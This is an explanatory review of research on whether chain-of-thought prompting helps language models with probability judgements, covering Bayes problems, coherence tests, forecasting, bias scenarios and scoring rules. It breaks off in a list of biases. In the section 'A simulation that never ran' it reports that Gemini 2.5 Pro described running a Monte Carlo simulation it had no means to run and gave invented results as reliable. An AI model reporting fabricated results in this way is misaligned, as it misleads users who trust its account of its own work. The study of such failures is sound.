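# Does chain-of-thought prompting improve LLM judgement under uncertainty, and when do reasoning steps and final answers disagree?

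## Probability judgements, ways of prompting, and how answers are scored

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. People increasingly use LLMs for help with judgements under uncertainty, which are estimates and choices they have to make before they know all the facts. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgement Under Uncertainty*, give the outcome of an election, the guilt of a defendant and the future value of the dollar as examples. The two psychologists studied how people assess likelihood in such cases, and the errors they found have since become standard test material for language models.

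Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The written steps are the chain of thought (CoT), and an answer given without them is a direct answer. The practice spread in 2022 because it greatly improved results on mathematical word problems. Its benefit for probability judgements is less obvious, because sometimes there is no procedure for the steps to follow, and sometimes nobody knows the right answer when the model gives its own. The steps and the answer can also disagree, since a model can reach a wrong figure after sound reasoning or a right one after muddled reasoning.

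### A worked problem

Suppose 1% of people in a group have a disease. A test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it and for 10% of those who do not. One member of the group tests positive. How likely is this person to have the disease?

The 1% is the base rate, or prior: the probability of a hypothesis before anyone considers the new evidence. The question asks for the posterior, which is the probability once the evidence is in. Bayes' rule gives the posterior from the prior and the behaviour of the test (the vertical bar reads "given"):

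P(disease | positive) = P(positive | disease) × P(disease) / [P(positive | disease) × P(disease) + P(positive | no disease) × P(no disease)]

The true positives come to 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the false positives to 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. The posterior is therefore 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099) = 8.33%. Counting people gives the same result. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, while 99 of the 990 healthy people also test positive. So 9 of the 108 people who test positive have the disease.

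Most people expect a much higher figure. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* discusses a nearly identical problem about mammograms, where the answer is about 8%, and notes that even physicians expect more. According to *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, studies have repeatedly found that most physicians do not know how to do the calculation. A common mistake is to answer 90%, which confuses the chance of a positive result given the disease with the chance of the disease given a positive result. Another is to leave out one of the terms. The problem is also a useful test for language models because it breaks into a few small steps, and a model can get any one of them wrong while getting the others right.

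### Four ways to ask

The simplest prompt, a request for a direct answer, contains the question and an instruction to reply with only a percentage. The model has to do anything it does with the 1%, the 90% and the 10% without writing it down.

In zero-shot chain of thought, the prompt tells the model to reason in steps but includes no solved example. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which adds "Let's think step by step" after the question. The model was prompted twice, first to produce the reasoning and then to give a final figure. The second prompt repeated the question and the reasoning and added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, the method raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time from 17.7% to 78.7%. In the disease problem, the model would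 ideally write out the two products and the division before giving 8.33%.

Few-shot prompting puts one or more solved examples before the question. An example for the disease problem might describe a condition that affects 20% of people and a test with an 80% detection rate and 30% false positives. The prompt can show only the solution, 40%, or it can also show the working, 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.24) = 40%. Few-shot prompting with bare answers became popular after work by Brown and colleagues in 2020. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the working to each example, which was the original form of chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight for most of their word-problem tests. Nye and colleagues had earlier used "scratchpads" of intermediate computations, mainly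 on programming tasks, according to *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). When Wei and colleagues had the model give its answer before its reasoning, it did about as well as with no reasoning.

Self-consistency samples several chains of thought for the same question and keeps the most common final answer. The chains can differ because the software picks each token partly at random. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains for each question. If five chains for the disease problem ended in 8.33%, 90%, 8.33%, 0.9% and 8.33%, the method would return 8.33%. Wang and colleagues expected correct lines of reasoning to agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones do. They also point out that the method needs a fixed set of possible answers. This is awkward for probabilities, because somebody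 has to decide whether "8.3%", "1 in 12" and "about 8%" count as the same answer, and forecasts on a scale from 0 to 100 may all differ.

### What reasoning models changed

In 2022, models usually wrote out reasoning steps only if the prompt asked for them. A reasoning model is trained to produce a long chain of thought before it answers, even if the prompt doesn't ask for one. Users can often limit this reasoning or choose an effort level, but these settings give less precise control than they appear to.

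Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, requested ceilings of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens from several models and recorded how many each model used. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within the ceilings and well below the higher ones, averaging 620 tokens under the largest. GPT-5.1 used no reasoning tokens at the zero setting and 116 to 118 at each of the other three, because the service converted those three ceilings into the same effort level. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning could not be turned off, and the model averaged 1,188 tokens when the requested ceiling was zero.

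A short reply is poor evidence that a model answered directly. In *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), the prompt asked for a single probability and never mentioned steps, yet the seven models averaged between 400 and 16,900 reasoning tokens per answer. Researchers comparing current models "with steps" and "without steps" need to check that the second condition had none. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated the cases by holding some models to a one-token reply, letting others write a chain of thought of up to 500 tokens, and running reasoning models at low and high effort. Adding "think step by step" to a reasoning model's prompt is a different intervention from adding it to a 2022 model's, because the newer model was probably going to reason anyway.

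### Four kinds of question

Researchers test probability judgement with questions that differ in what counts as a good answer, and a result for one kind may not hold for another.

Some questions, like the disease problem, have an answer that anyone can calculate. In *Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models*, Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024) built a dataset of such questions called BLInD. Each question describes up to ten linked events in plain sentences and gives all the necessary probabilities, and software computes the correct answer. Guiomar and colleagues used a game with four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time while the others show red half the time. The player samples the buttons for a few rounds and then names the biased one. Bayes' rule gives the probability that each button is the biased one after every round, so the best choice is always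 known, but even a perfect player wins only 67.8% of games. Because the best judgement the evidence allows can still turn out wrong, it helps to compare a model's answer with the calculated answer as well as the actual outcome.

Other questions test only coherence, meaning whether a set of stated probabilities obeys the rules of probability, which can be checked without knowing the true probabilities. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give the example of someone who assigns 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes of which exactly one must happen. The two probabilities should sum to 1, but this person should be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that will return exactly 1, a certain loss. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used identities of this sort in an early test of language models. Potash asked for the parts of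 a calculation in separate conversations, then combined them and compared the result with the model's direct estimate of the whole. In the disease problem, the parts imply that 10.8% of the group will test positive, so a model that accepts them but estimates the share of positives at 20% is incoherent.

Coherence is a weak requirement, because a model that gives our patient a 90% chance of being ill and a 10% chance of being healthy passes the test even if those probabilities are wrong. Incoherence is still some evidence of inaccuracy. Potash's questions also had known answers, and within every model less coherent responses tended to be less accurate, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62.

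Later events settle forecasting questions. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasting, gives "Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election?" as a typical example. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) avoids the wait by posing questions as of a past date and restricting the model to information published before then. One of its questions, dated 1 July 2026, is whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The official release of 13 August settles it. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a 70% forecast was reasonable, so researchers need many forecasts. They can then also check calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that turn out right.

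Finally, some vignettes include an irrelevant detail that should not change the answer. Suppose the disease problem also mentioned that 85 patients had visited the clinic that morning. The posterior would still be 8.33%, and an answer that moved towards 85 would show anchoring, one of the human tendencies described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Kraishan used 30 short business scenarios, each in a plain version and a version with a manipulation such as an anchor, and had the models choose from a numbered scale. The bias score is the shift in the average choice divided by the range of the scale. If the detail moves the average from option 5 to option 7 on an 11-point scale, the score is 2/10, or 0.2. Like coherence, this score measures consistency, not accuracy, so a model that wrongly answers 90% to both versions of the disease problem has a bias score of zero.

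### Three measures of error

Absolute error is the distance between the stated probability and the correct one. An answer of 50% to the disease problem is off by 0.417.

The Brier score is (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

KL divergence measures how far a set of stated probabilities is from the correct set. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the possible outcomes, where p is the correct probability and q is the stated one. An answer of 50% to the disease problem has a KL divergence of 0.41.

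The table scores four possible answers in all three ways. The Brier column shows the average score over many patients who test positive, one in twelve of whom is ill.

| Stated probability of disease | Absolute error | Average Brier score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.33% (correct) | 0 | 0.076 | 0 |
| 0.9% | 0.074 | 0.082 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.417 | 0.250 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.817 | 0.743 | 1.83 |

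The Brier score needs only the outcome, so it is the natural choice for forecasts. It is also "strictly proper", which means forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. But it takes many cases to separate a correct answer from a somewhat wrong one. The correct answer of 8.33% and the wrong answer of 0.9% have similar average scores, and the wrong answer scores better for every patient who turns out to be healthy.

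Filbry and colleagues compute KL divergence in the direction that penalises a model more for nearly ruling out something still possible. They chose this direction because a scientist who discards a viable hypothesis too early may never return to it. A stated probability of exactly zero would make the divergence infinite, so they replace it with one in a million.

When the correct probability can be calculated, researchers may also mark answers right or wrong. Nafar and colleagues counted an answer as right if it was within 0.01 of the correct probability. They rejected squared and absolute error because the models they tested were either almost exactly right or far off, so the average error would mostly have reflected the size of the misses. Widening the margin to 0.05 hardly changed the number of correct answers.

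### When the steps and the answer disagree

All of these measures look at the answer alone. Adding the steps gives four combinations:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Right steps** | Computes 0.009 / 0.108 = 0.0833 and answers "8.33%" | Computes 0.009 / 0.108 = 0.0833 and answers "83.3%" |
| **Wrong steps** | Ignores false positives, computes 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9% and answers "less than half" | Takes the 90% detection rate for the posterior and answers "more than half" |

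A mismatch is a response whose steps and answer differ in correctness, or whose answer does not follow from its steps. A response can meet one condition without meeting the other. "83.3%" does not follow from 0.0833, whereas "less than half" does follow from 0.9%, and the problem is how the model got the 0.9%. Faithfulness, the degree to which the written steps reflect what actually produced the answer, is a separate matter. A model could write the correct formula and the correct result even if the formula did not lead to the result.

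Both kinds of mismatch occur in practice. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models classic reasoning puzzles and recorded whether the reasoning was sound and whether the answer was right. In one response, Google's Bard gave correct reasoning that a puzzle required turning over two cards, but its final answer included only one of them.

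The model that ignores false positives is harder to catch, partly because of how the question is scored. "Less than half" is correct for every value from zero up to 50%, so a marker who sees only that phrase cannot tell the model's 0.9% from the correct 8.33%. The flaw shows up if the base rate is raised to 50%. The same method then gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%, which is still "less than half", but the correct posterior is now 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of faulty reasoning that led to a correct answer, in a physics problem that asked how many values in a certain series lie below 14. A model wrongly argued that two of the values were identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

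Asking for a number instead of a yes or no catches many of these errors. The answer of 0.9% falls well outside the 0.01 margin used by Nafar and colleagues. Smaller errors can still pass. A model that treats the whole group as healthy, rather than 99% of it, will compute 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1) = 8.26% and receive full marks. A model might also give the memorised answer to a famous puzzle after poor working. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that assesses individual reasoning steps, describes similar cases in which memorised knowledge corrected the final answer.

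Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions with correct answers by hand and found two that were right by coincidence. Finding such cases usually requires reading the solutions. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) observe in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that a developer can easily filter out faulty solutions that end in a wrong answer, because a program can compare the answer with the key. Faulty solutions that end in a right answer pass that filter, so Uesato and colleagues had to pay human annotators to check the steps.

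## Asking for steps when the answer can be calculated

Written steps are most likely to help when Bayes' rule determines the answer, because the model has a procedure to follow. Experiments since 2024 have found large benefits on such problems, and by 2026 some reasoning models matched the exact posterior on the simpler ones. The steps still fail when a calculation is too long, involves much counting or has no exact formula, though running a program fixes most of these failures.

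### Questions about linked events

Nafar and colleagues ran an early test with their BLInD questions. In one example, a green event has a 40% probability. A pink event has a 22% probability if the green event happens and 87% if it does not. The overall probability of the pink event is therefore 0.4 × 0.22 + 0.6 × 0.87 = 0.61. Longer questions add events, each of which depends on at most one other. The probability tables for a two-event question have six entries, and the tables for a ten-event question have 38.

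The test covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, with 100 questions of each size. GPT-4 got 44% of the two-event questions right when it answered directly and 79% with zero-shot chain of thought. On ten-event questions, its accuracy rose from 2% to 6%. Averaged over all sizes, chain of thought raised accuracy from 14% to 24% for GPT-4, from 8% to 21% for Llama 3 and from 7% to 9% for GPT-3.5.

GPT-4 read the questions correctly but made mistakes when it used the numbers. In separate tests, it extracted every probability and identified every link between events correctly, even with ten events.

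Nafar and colleagues then had the models write code. In the version closest to ordinary chain of thought, the model explains its reasoning and writes the sums and products in Python, which calculates them. In the simulation version, the model writes a program that plays out all the events at random many times and counts how often the outcome in question occurs. In the ProbLog version, the model only translates the sentences and the question into ProbLog, a programming language for probabilistic logic, and existing software does the inference.

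The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent. The prompts for all three program-based methods included three solved examples, so the fairest comparison is with the chain-of-thought prompt that also included three.

| Method | 2 events | 3 events | 5 events | 10 events | Average, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 44 | 23 | 9 | 2 | 14 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 79 | 63 | 10 | 6 | 24 |
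| Chain of thought with three examples | 78 | 64 | 25 | 7 | 29 |
| Python arithmetic | 100 | 86 | 58 | 7 | 48 |
| Simulation in Python | 100 | 99 | 100 | 88 | 94 |
| ProbLog | 99 | 98 | 100 | 96 | 98 |

Doing the arithmetic in Python prevents multiplication errors, but it did no better than plain steps on questions with ten events because the model still had to work out which sums and products to write. Ten yes-or-no events can combine in 1,024 ways, so the model had to find a sequence of smaller sums that avoids listing them all. A simulation doesn't require this, since the program only has to draw each event after the one it depends on, and the question gives those dependencies. Much of the gain on long questions therefore came from sparing the model the planning as well as the arithmetic.

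Results were similar on 100 questions adapted from CLADDER, a dataset with more natural wording and at most four variables per question. GPT-4 scored 20% with direct answers, 65% with zero-shot chain of thought and 96% with Python arithmetic. The wording seems to have mattered less than the number of variables.

These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current one can do. The BLInD results are still useful because they separate reading the problem, planning the calculation and carrying it out.

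### Updating beliefs after several experiments

Filbry and colleagues tested newer models on evidence that arrives one piece at a time. Their ProteinWorld task is set in an invented laboratory with eight classes of protein, each with its own typical attributes, and six experiments that measure those attributes. The model receives the full description, a prior and the results so far, and assigns a probability to each class. Every world has new names and numbers, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. A program called the "Bayesian oracle" computes the correct posterior by applying Bayes' rule to the same information.

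In the simple version, an experiment reveals the exact value of one attribute, and each class has a normal distribution of values. In one small example, the classes are four equally likely proteins and the reading is −1.47. Readings centre on −0.78 for a protein called Xylocorein and on 0.94 for one called Nebulase. The density at −1.47 is 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and close to zero for the other two. The posterior for Xylocorein is therefore 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012) = 0.967.

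Without reasoning, Google's Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein a probability of 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. It ranked the two correctly but made Nebulase about ten times too likely, for a KL divergence of about 0.32. With reasoning, it gave 0.967 and 0.033, the same as the oracle.

The full test had 40 runs with up to six experiments each. Within a few experiments, the estimates of all five models that Filbry and colleagues ran without reasoning were far from the oracle's. These errors also made the models worse at choosing what to measure next. By the end, they gave the true protein a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an oracle that chose its own experiments did.

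The second task was 20 Questions, in which the model tries to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers. The true probabilities are unknown, so the model's judgement of several answers together is compared with its estimates for each answer. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 90% and 80% if the animal is an otter, and 90% and 40% if it is a beaver. The products are 0.72 and 0.36, so when the model judges both answers together, it should rate the otter twice as probable as the beaver. Models without reasoning broke this rule badly after a few questions, and the weaker ones almost never favoured the right animal by the end.

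*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) found a similar problem with coin flips. It showed seven open models a coin's results one flip at a time and asked them to predict the next. The probability of heads was taken directly from each model's output probabilities, so the models wrote no reasoning first. If every possible bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, the correct estimate is (1 + heads) / (2 + flips), or 67% after three heads in four flips. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%.

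Reasoning closed most of this gap in Filbry and colleagues' work. Three of their five models had a reasoning mode. With it on, KL divergence in the simple ProteinWorld stayed close to zero regardless of the number of earlier experiments, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the oracle did. In 20 Questions, reasoning reduced the error for all three models, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The ProteinWorld comparison is cleaner because in 20 Questions the researchers read probabilities from the output tokens when reasoning was off but had the model write them down when it was on, so part of the difference there could come from how they obtained the probabilities.

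In the reasoning traces that Filbry and colleagues inspected, the models set up Bayes' rule correctly. The remaining errors occurred when a model miscalculated the densities by hand or ran out of tokens before finishing. The models also kept checking correct answers for thousands of tokens, which is a drawback for anyone who needs a new posterior after every experiment.

### A simulation that never ran

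The hard version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula. The hidden attributes depend on one another through squares and other non-linear functions, and the experiments give noisy readings that mix several attributes. Calculating how likely a reading is for a given protein requires averaging over every combination of hidden values the protein could have. The usual method is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random combinations and averages the results.

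Filbry and colleagues gave this version to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model. Without any prompting, it identified that the problem had no exact solution and proposed Monte Carlo simulation. It then described drawing the samples and reported invented results, although it had no means of running a program. Google's summary of the model's reasoning includes the sentence "This gives me a reliable estimate".

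When the researchers told the model not to simulate, it used rough approximations instead and concluded that two of the four proteins were impossible. The table shows the posteriors for one example after two experiments, with the KL divergence from the oracle in the last column.

| Condition | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 36.0% | 21.6% | 16.2% | 26.1% | 0 |
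| Reasoning and code | 37.2% | 21.4% | 14.8% | 26.6% | under 0.01 |
| Reasoning only | 10.2% | 0.8% | 4.3% | 84.7% | 1.1 |
| Reasoning, no simulation allowed | 54.6% | 45.4% | 0% | 0% | 4.9 |

The approximation has the worst KL divergence, even though the invented simulation misplaces more probability overall. This is because the approximation assigns zero probability to two proteins whose correct combined probability is 42%.

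With access to Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem the same way and then actually ran the simulation, with a million samples for each protein. Its answer differed from the oracle's by about as much as random sampling would explain. Over all 40 runs, using code brought both the KL divergence and the performance gap close to zero.

The reasoning before the invented figures was sound, so a reader who checked only the method would have approved it. Not every model invents figures. Gemma 4 31B recognised that it could not run code and went straight to an approximation. Readers who see a simulation described in a chain of thought should still check that the system had a tool to run it.

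### Consistency within and between conversations

ProteinWorld puts the prior and all the evidence into a single conversation, but people often ask related questions on different days or send them to a model separately through a program. Filbry and colleagues tested whether the answers are still consistent with each other by looking for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together guarantee a loss, like the pair in the previous section.

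They wrote 30 scenarios based on real forecasting questions. Ten paired an event with its opposite, so the two probabilities should sum to 1. Ten raised a threshold in stages, so the probability of meeting it should never increase. The other ten worded the same question in two ways.

In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that somebody else would. It gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. It put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027 at 3%, but at 10% when asked whether the death toll would "reach four figures".

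The test covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model without a reasoning mode. For nearly every combination of model and rule, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book when the questions came in separate conversations. When the questions came in one conversation, the rate fell for all three models, to 10% for Gemini and one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

Some of the inconsistency between conversations may be due to chance, because the models' answers were partly random and any difference counted as a violation. Consistency within a conversation is easier, because once the model has written 50% for a Democratic victory, it only has to subtract that from 100%. Still, the result shows that reasoning about each question separately is not enough to make the answers consistent. Gemini gave the answers above with reasoning on at a low setting, but it could not adjust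 its answers to a figure it had no record of.

A user who needs several related probabilities to be consistent should therefore ask for them together. Asking again in a new conversation is still useful because it shows how much the first answers depended on wording and chance.

### Collecting evidence and drawing a conclusion

In most of these tests, the evidence came with the question. Investigators also have to decide what to look at, and Guiomar and colleagues measured that skill separately. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others show it half the time. The player has 2 to 15 rounds to find that button. Some buttons are unavailable in some rounds, which forces the player to consider alternatives.

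Each button starts with a 25% probability of being the biased one. Suppose the player presses A and sees red. The weight for A becomes 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and the weight for each of the others 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Dividing by the total of 0.6 gives 37.5% for A and 20.8% for each of the others. If A then shows green, its probability drops to 10.7% and each of the others rises to 29.8%. The best strategy in this game is to press the available button with the highest probability in every round and name the most probable button at the end.

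The 46 people who completed the experiment played 100 games each and won about 61%, against 67.8% for a perfect player.

Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often a player would have won by drawing the best possible conclusion from the evidence it collected. The gap between this rate and a perfect player's success rate is the sampling loss, and the gap between this rate and the player's actual success rate is the inference loss. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini could have won about 60% of games with the evidence it collected but won only 49%, an inference loss of 11 points. At high effort, it could have won 64% and won 63%.

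Across eight reasoning models, going from low to high effort cut the inference loss, which comes from the models' conclusions, by an average of 10.9 percentage points. It cut the sampling loss, which comes from their choice of buttons, by only 3.0. At high effort, the models' inference loss averaged 2.9 points and their sampling loss 5.1. People had the opposite pattern, with 5.8 and 1.5. Several models had a lower inference loss than people at high effort, but every model had a higher sampling loss, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance only for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

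These comparisons are between less and more reasoning, since the low setting still allows some. They also don't show how the models differ. Grok 3 mini, for example, had an inference loss of only 1.7 points at low effort, and more reasoning did not reduce it. The study used a single version of the game, so different odds or more buttons could change the size of the effect.

Averaged across the eight models, the final decision improved most, and more writing alone does not explain this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at high effort wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens in the rounds where it chose a button, but only 2,000 to 5,000 for the final decision. When a user lets a model decide which documents to read or which tests to order, those choices may improve less than the model's reasoning about the evidence.

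In one 15-round game, button A had shown three reds and one green, C five reds and two greens, and B and D one of each colour. Bayes' rule gives A a 44% probability, C 29%, and B and D 14% each. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b noted only that C had come up red twice and answered C. At high effort, it listed all 15 results, counted them by button and correctly answered A.

The longer reasoning was flawed, however, because it first arrived at A by comparing the share of reds, which was 75% for A and 71% for C, without accounting for how often the player had pressed each button. This shortcut happened to agree with Bayes' rule in this game, but it would not if one button had shown red on its only press and another on nine presses out of ten. The shortcut would then favour the first button, whereas Bayes' rule favours the second by a factor of 22.

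### Why writing down intermediate results helps

In the disease problem from the previous section, a model that reasons in steps writes down 0.009 for the true positives and 0.099 for the false positives. Both numbers are then in its context when it does the division. A model that answers directly has to get from the three given percentages to 8.33% without writing down intermediate results.

According to *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), the underlying limitation is that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, has no memory it can change as it turns a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs. It can get around this by writing intermediate tokens and reading them back. But the argument concerns a simplified model that solves one specific task, and the paper warns against equating that model's intermediate tokens with the chain of thought that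 a full language model writes.

*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) also tested this experimentally. It replaced an intermediate result in a chain of thought and checked whether the final answer changed to match, which it often did on both tasks tested. The tokens holding intermediate results also mattered more than the rest of the text. On tasks like these, at least, the model was using the numbers it had written.

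The results on uncertainty fit this account. If the steps work as a memory, they should help most when there is more to remember. In the button game, Guiomar and colleagues found that models at high reasoning effort gained about 40 percentage points between 2-round and 15-round games, while models limited to a single-token reply gained about 37 points less. The coherence tests also fit, because a model can use its earlier answers in a conversation as a written record.

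### Where written steps still fail

A model can still make mistakes when it writes out each step. If it gets every step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish a 10-step calculation without error about 82% of the time, but a 50-step calculation only about 36% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be so regular, and a model that checks its work will catch some of them. Still, this helps explain how GPT-4 could almost never answer a ten-event question correctly even when it read the question perfectly.

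LLMs are particularly weak at counting. Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, gave models observations of several variables at once and asked for the most common combination. Some prompts contained a table of how often each combination had occurred, while others listed the raw observations. The prompts let the models explain their reasoning but, in all but one condition, told them not to write code. The figures below show GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy.

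| Information given | 12 possible combinations | 27 | 36 | 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of frequencies | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| Raw observations | 87% | 71% | 55% | 28% |
| Raw observations and code | 100% | 100% | 99% | 97% |

Each list had five observations for each possible combination, so the longest had 270. The question was the same in every row, and the model could answer it almost perfectly once the counting was done for it. Written reasoning did not make up for poor counting, but the study had no direct-answer condition, so it does not show how much the reasoning contributed.

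Conditional probabilities were harder than overall ones because the model has to select the relevant rows and add them up before it can divide. In one example, 30 of 60 observations have X = A. Among those 30, the variable Z takes the value E 15 times, F 9 times and G 6 times, so its conditional probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On the largest tables, Llama 3.1 8B put about 20% of the probability on the wrong values on average, compared with 1.6% for GPT-4.1 mini. The difference between models was much smaller for overall probabilities, where the model only has to divide each count by the total.

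Pournemat and colleagues also asked models to produce random samples from a distribution, as a Monte Carlo simulation without code would require. The samples from GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B matched the overall frequencies more closely than those from Python's random number generator, but real random samples vary more than that. The order of the models' values also showed that they weren't random. A standard test for correlation between neighbouring values gives about 2 for independent samples, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.15. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, wrote in its response that it ought to shuffle its list but had no way to do so.

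A model running a simulation "in the head" therefore cannot draw independent samples, and it could not write out a million of them anyway.

### Steps alone or steps with code

Asking for code is only useful if something runs it. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared three conditions on 40 algorithmic tasks. The model either reasoned in ordinary language, wrote code and traced through it, or wrote code that a computer ran. Running the code beat ordinary language by 31.6 percentage points. Tracing through it beat ordinary language by 0.15 points, which is no real difference. The tasks had exact answers and were not about probability, but the result agrees with ProteinWorld, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had the right procedure and needed a computer to carry it out.

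For a problem the size of the disease example, steps alone should be enough with a current reasoning model. The calculation has two products, a sum and a division, and a person can check it in a minute. ProteinWorld's simple version is much longer, and reasoning models still came close to the exact answer. Code is the better choice when the problem has many linked events, the evidence is a long list of raw observations, or the answer requires a simulation. Running the code also adds little time. Nafar and colleagues found that the programs ran in milliseconds, while generating the text took seconds.

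Code can also be an alternative to a reasoning model. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) describes a method that lets an ordinary model write code, run it and build on the results over several rounds. With only five training problems for each kind of task, these models matched or beat reasoning models on a range of tasks. Few of the probability experiments make this comparison directly, so it is unclear how far the result applies to Bayesian updating.

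Another option is to ask the model only for individual probabilities and combine them with a fixed program. BED-LLM, a system for playing 20 Questions, prompts the model for the probability of each answer for each animal, then updates the probability of each animal in code. Filbry and colleagues found that a single prompt that left the whole process to the model did about as well as BED-LLM, and sometimes better, with three current reasoning models. They still recommend keeping an explicit record of the probabilities, partly so that people can inspect it and partly because separate conversations tend to give different results.

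Running code does not correct a mistake in the problem setup. If a model enters the disease test's false-positive rate as 90% instead of 10%, Python will compute 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.891) and return 1%. The weaker models tested on BLInD also wrote programs that failed to run, and GPT-3.5 reached only 62% with ProbLog, mainly because of errors in the code. A user who asks for steps with code can check for these problems by comparing the numbers in the program with those in the question and looking for the output of an actual run.

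## Asking for steps when there is no formula to apply

People make many judgements without the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs. Someone estimating next year's sales, or forecasting whether a government will fall, has facts to weigh but no formula for combining them. A model can still write out steps, but a step such as "this matters more than that" cannot be checked against a correct value. On these questions, writing out steps helps less, and less reliably, than it does on problems that can be calculated, and it sometimes makes answers worse.

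### When some of the numbers are missing

*Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li and Rui, 2024) tested the leading models of the time on problems that supply only part of what Bayes' rule requires. In one problem, psychologists have written descriptions of 100 professors, 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities. The model reads one of these descriptions, chosen at random, about a man named Jason, and gives the probability that he is a computer scientist. Another version swaps the two numbers.

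Nobody can calculate the correct answer, because the question does not say how much better the description fits one field than the other. But Bayes' rule still determines how the answers to the two versions should differ. Before taking the description into account, the odds that Jason is a computer scientist are 3 to 1 in one version and 1 to 3 in the other. The same description should multiply both odds by the same amount, so the final odds should still differ by a factor of 9.

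When the description fitted neither field in particular, GPT-4o answered 75% for the first version and 25% for the second, which are consistent with each other. When Jason sounded like a computer scientist, it answered 78% and 74%. If 78% is correct for the first version, the answer to the second should be about 28%. GPT-4o's answers here reflected how well Jason matched the stereotype and barely changed with the number of professors in each field. The other five models made the same mistake.

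Changing "indicate your probability" to "compute your probability" made models apply Bayes' rule in steps. This worked because the prompt contained the base rate. In a harder test, the model had to judge which of three fields a student named Adam belonged to, without being given any numbers. GPT-4o wrote out a full, correctly structured calculation only after four successive changes to the prompt, and the numbers it used were unreliable. When Li and Rui asked separately what share of students were in the field that seemed most likely for Adam, it answered 2% to 4%, but in the calculation it used figures between 10% and 30%. Newer models may recall such figures better, but a user who knows the base rate should still put it in the prompt.

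### Does more reasoning reduce bias?

Kraishan tested a prediction based on a common account in psychology, in which biases come from fast, intuitive thinking and slow deliberation can correct them. If a chain of thought works like deliberation, bias should shrink as the chain gets longer.

The 30 business scenarios cover six biases, with five scenarios for each:

- Anchoring is the pull of a number the person has just seen.
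- Framing is a change in preference when the same options appear as gains or as losses.
- Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain.
- Escalation of commitment means continuing with something because of what one has already put into it.
- Availability means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.
- Confirmation bias favours evidence for what one already believes.

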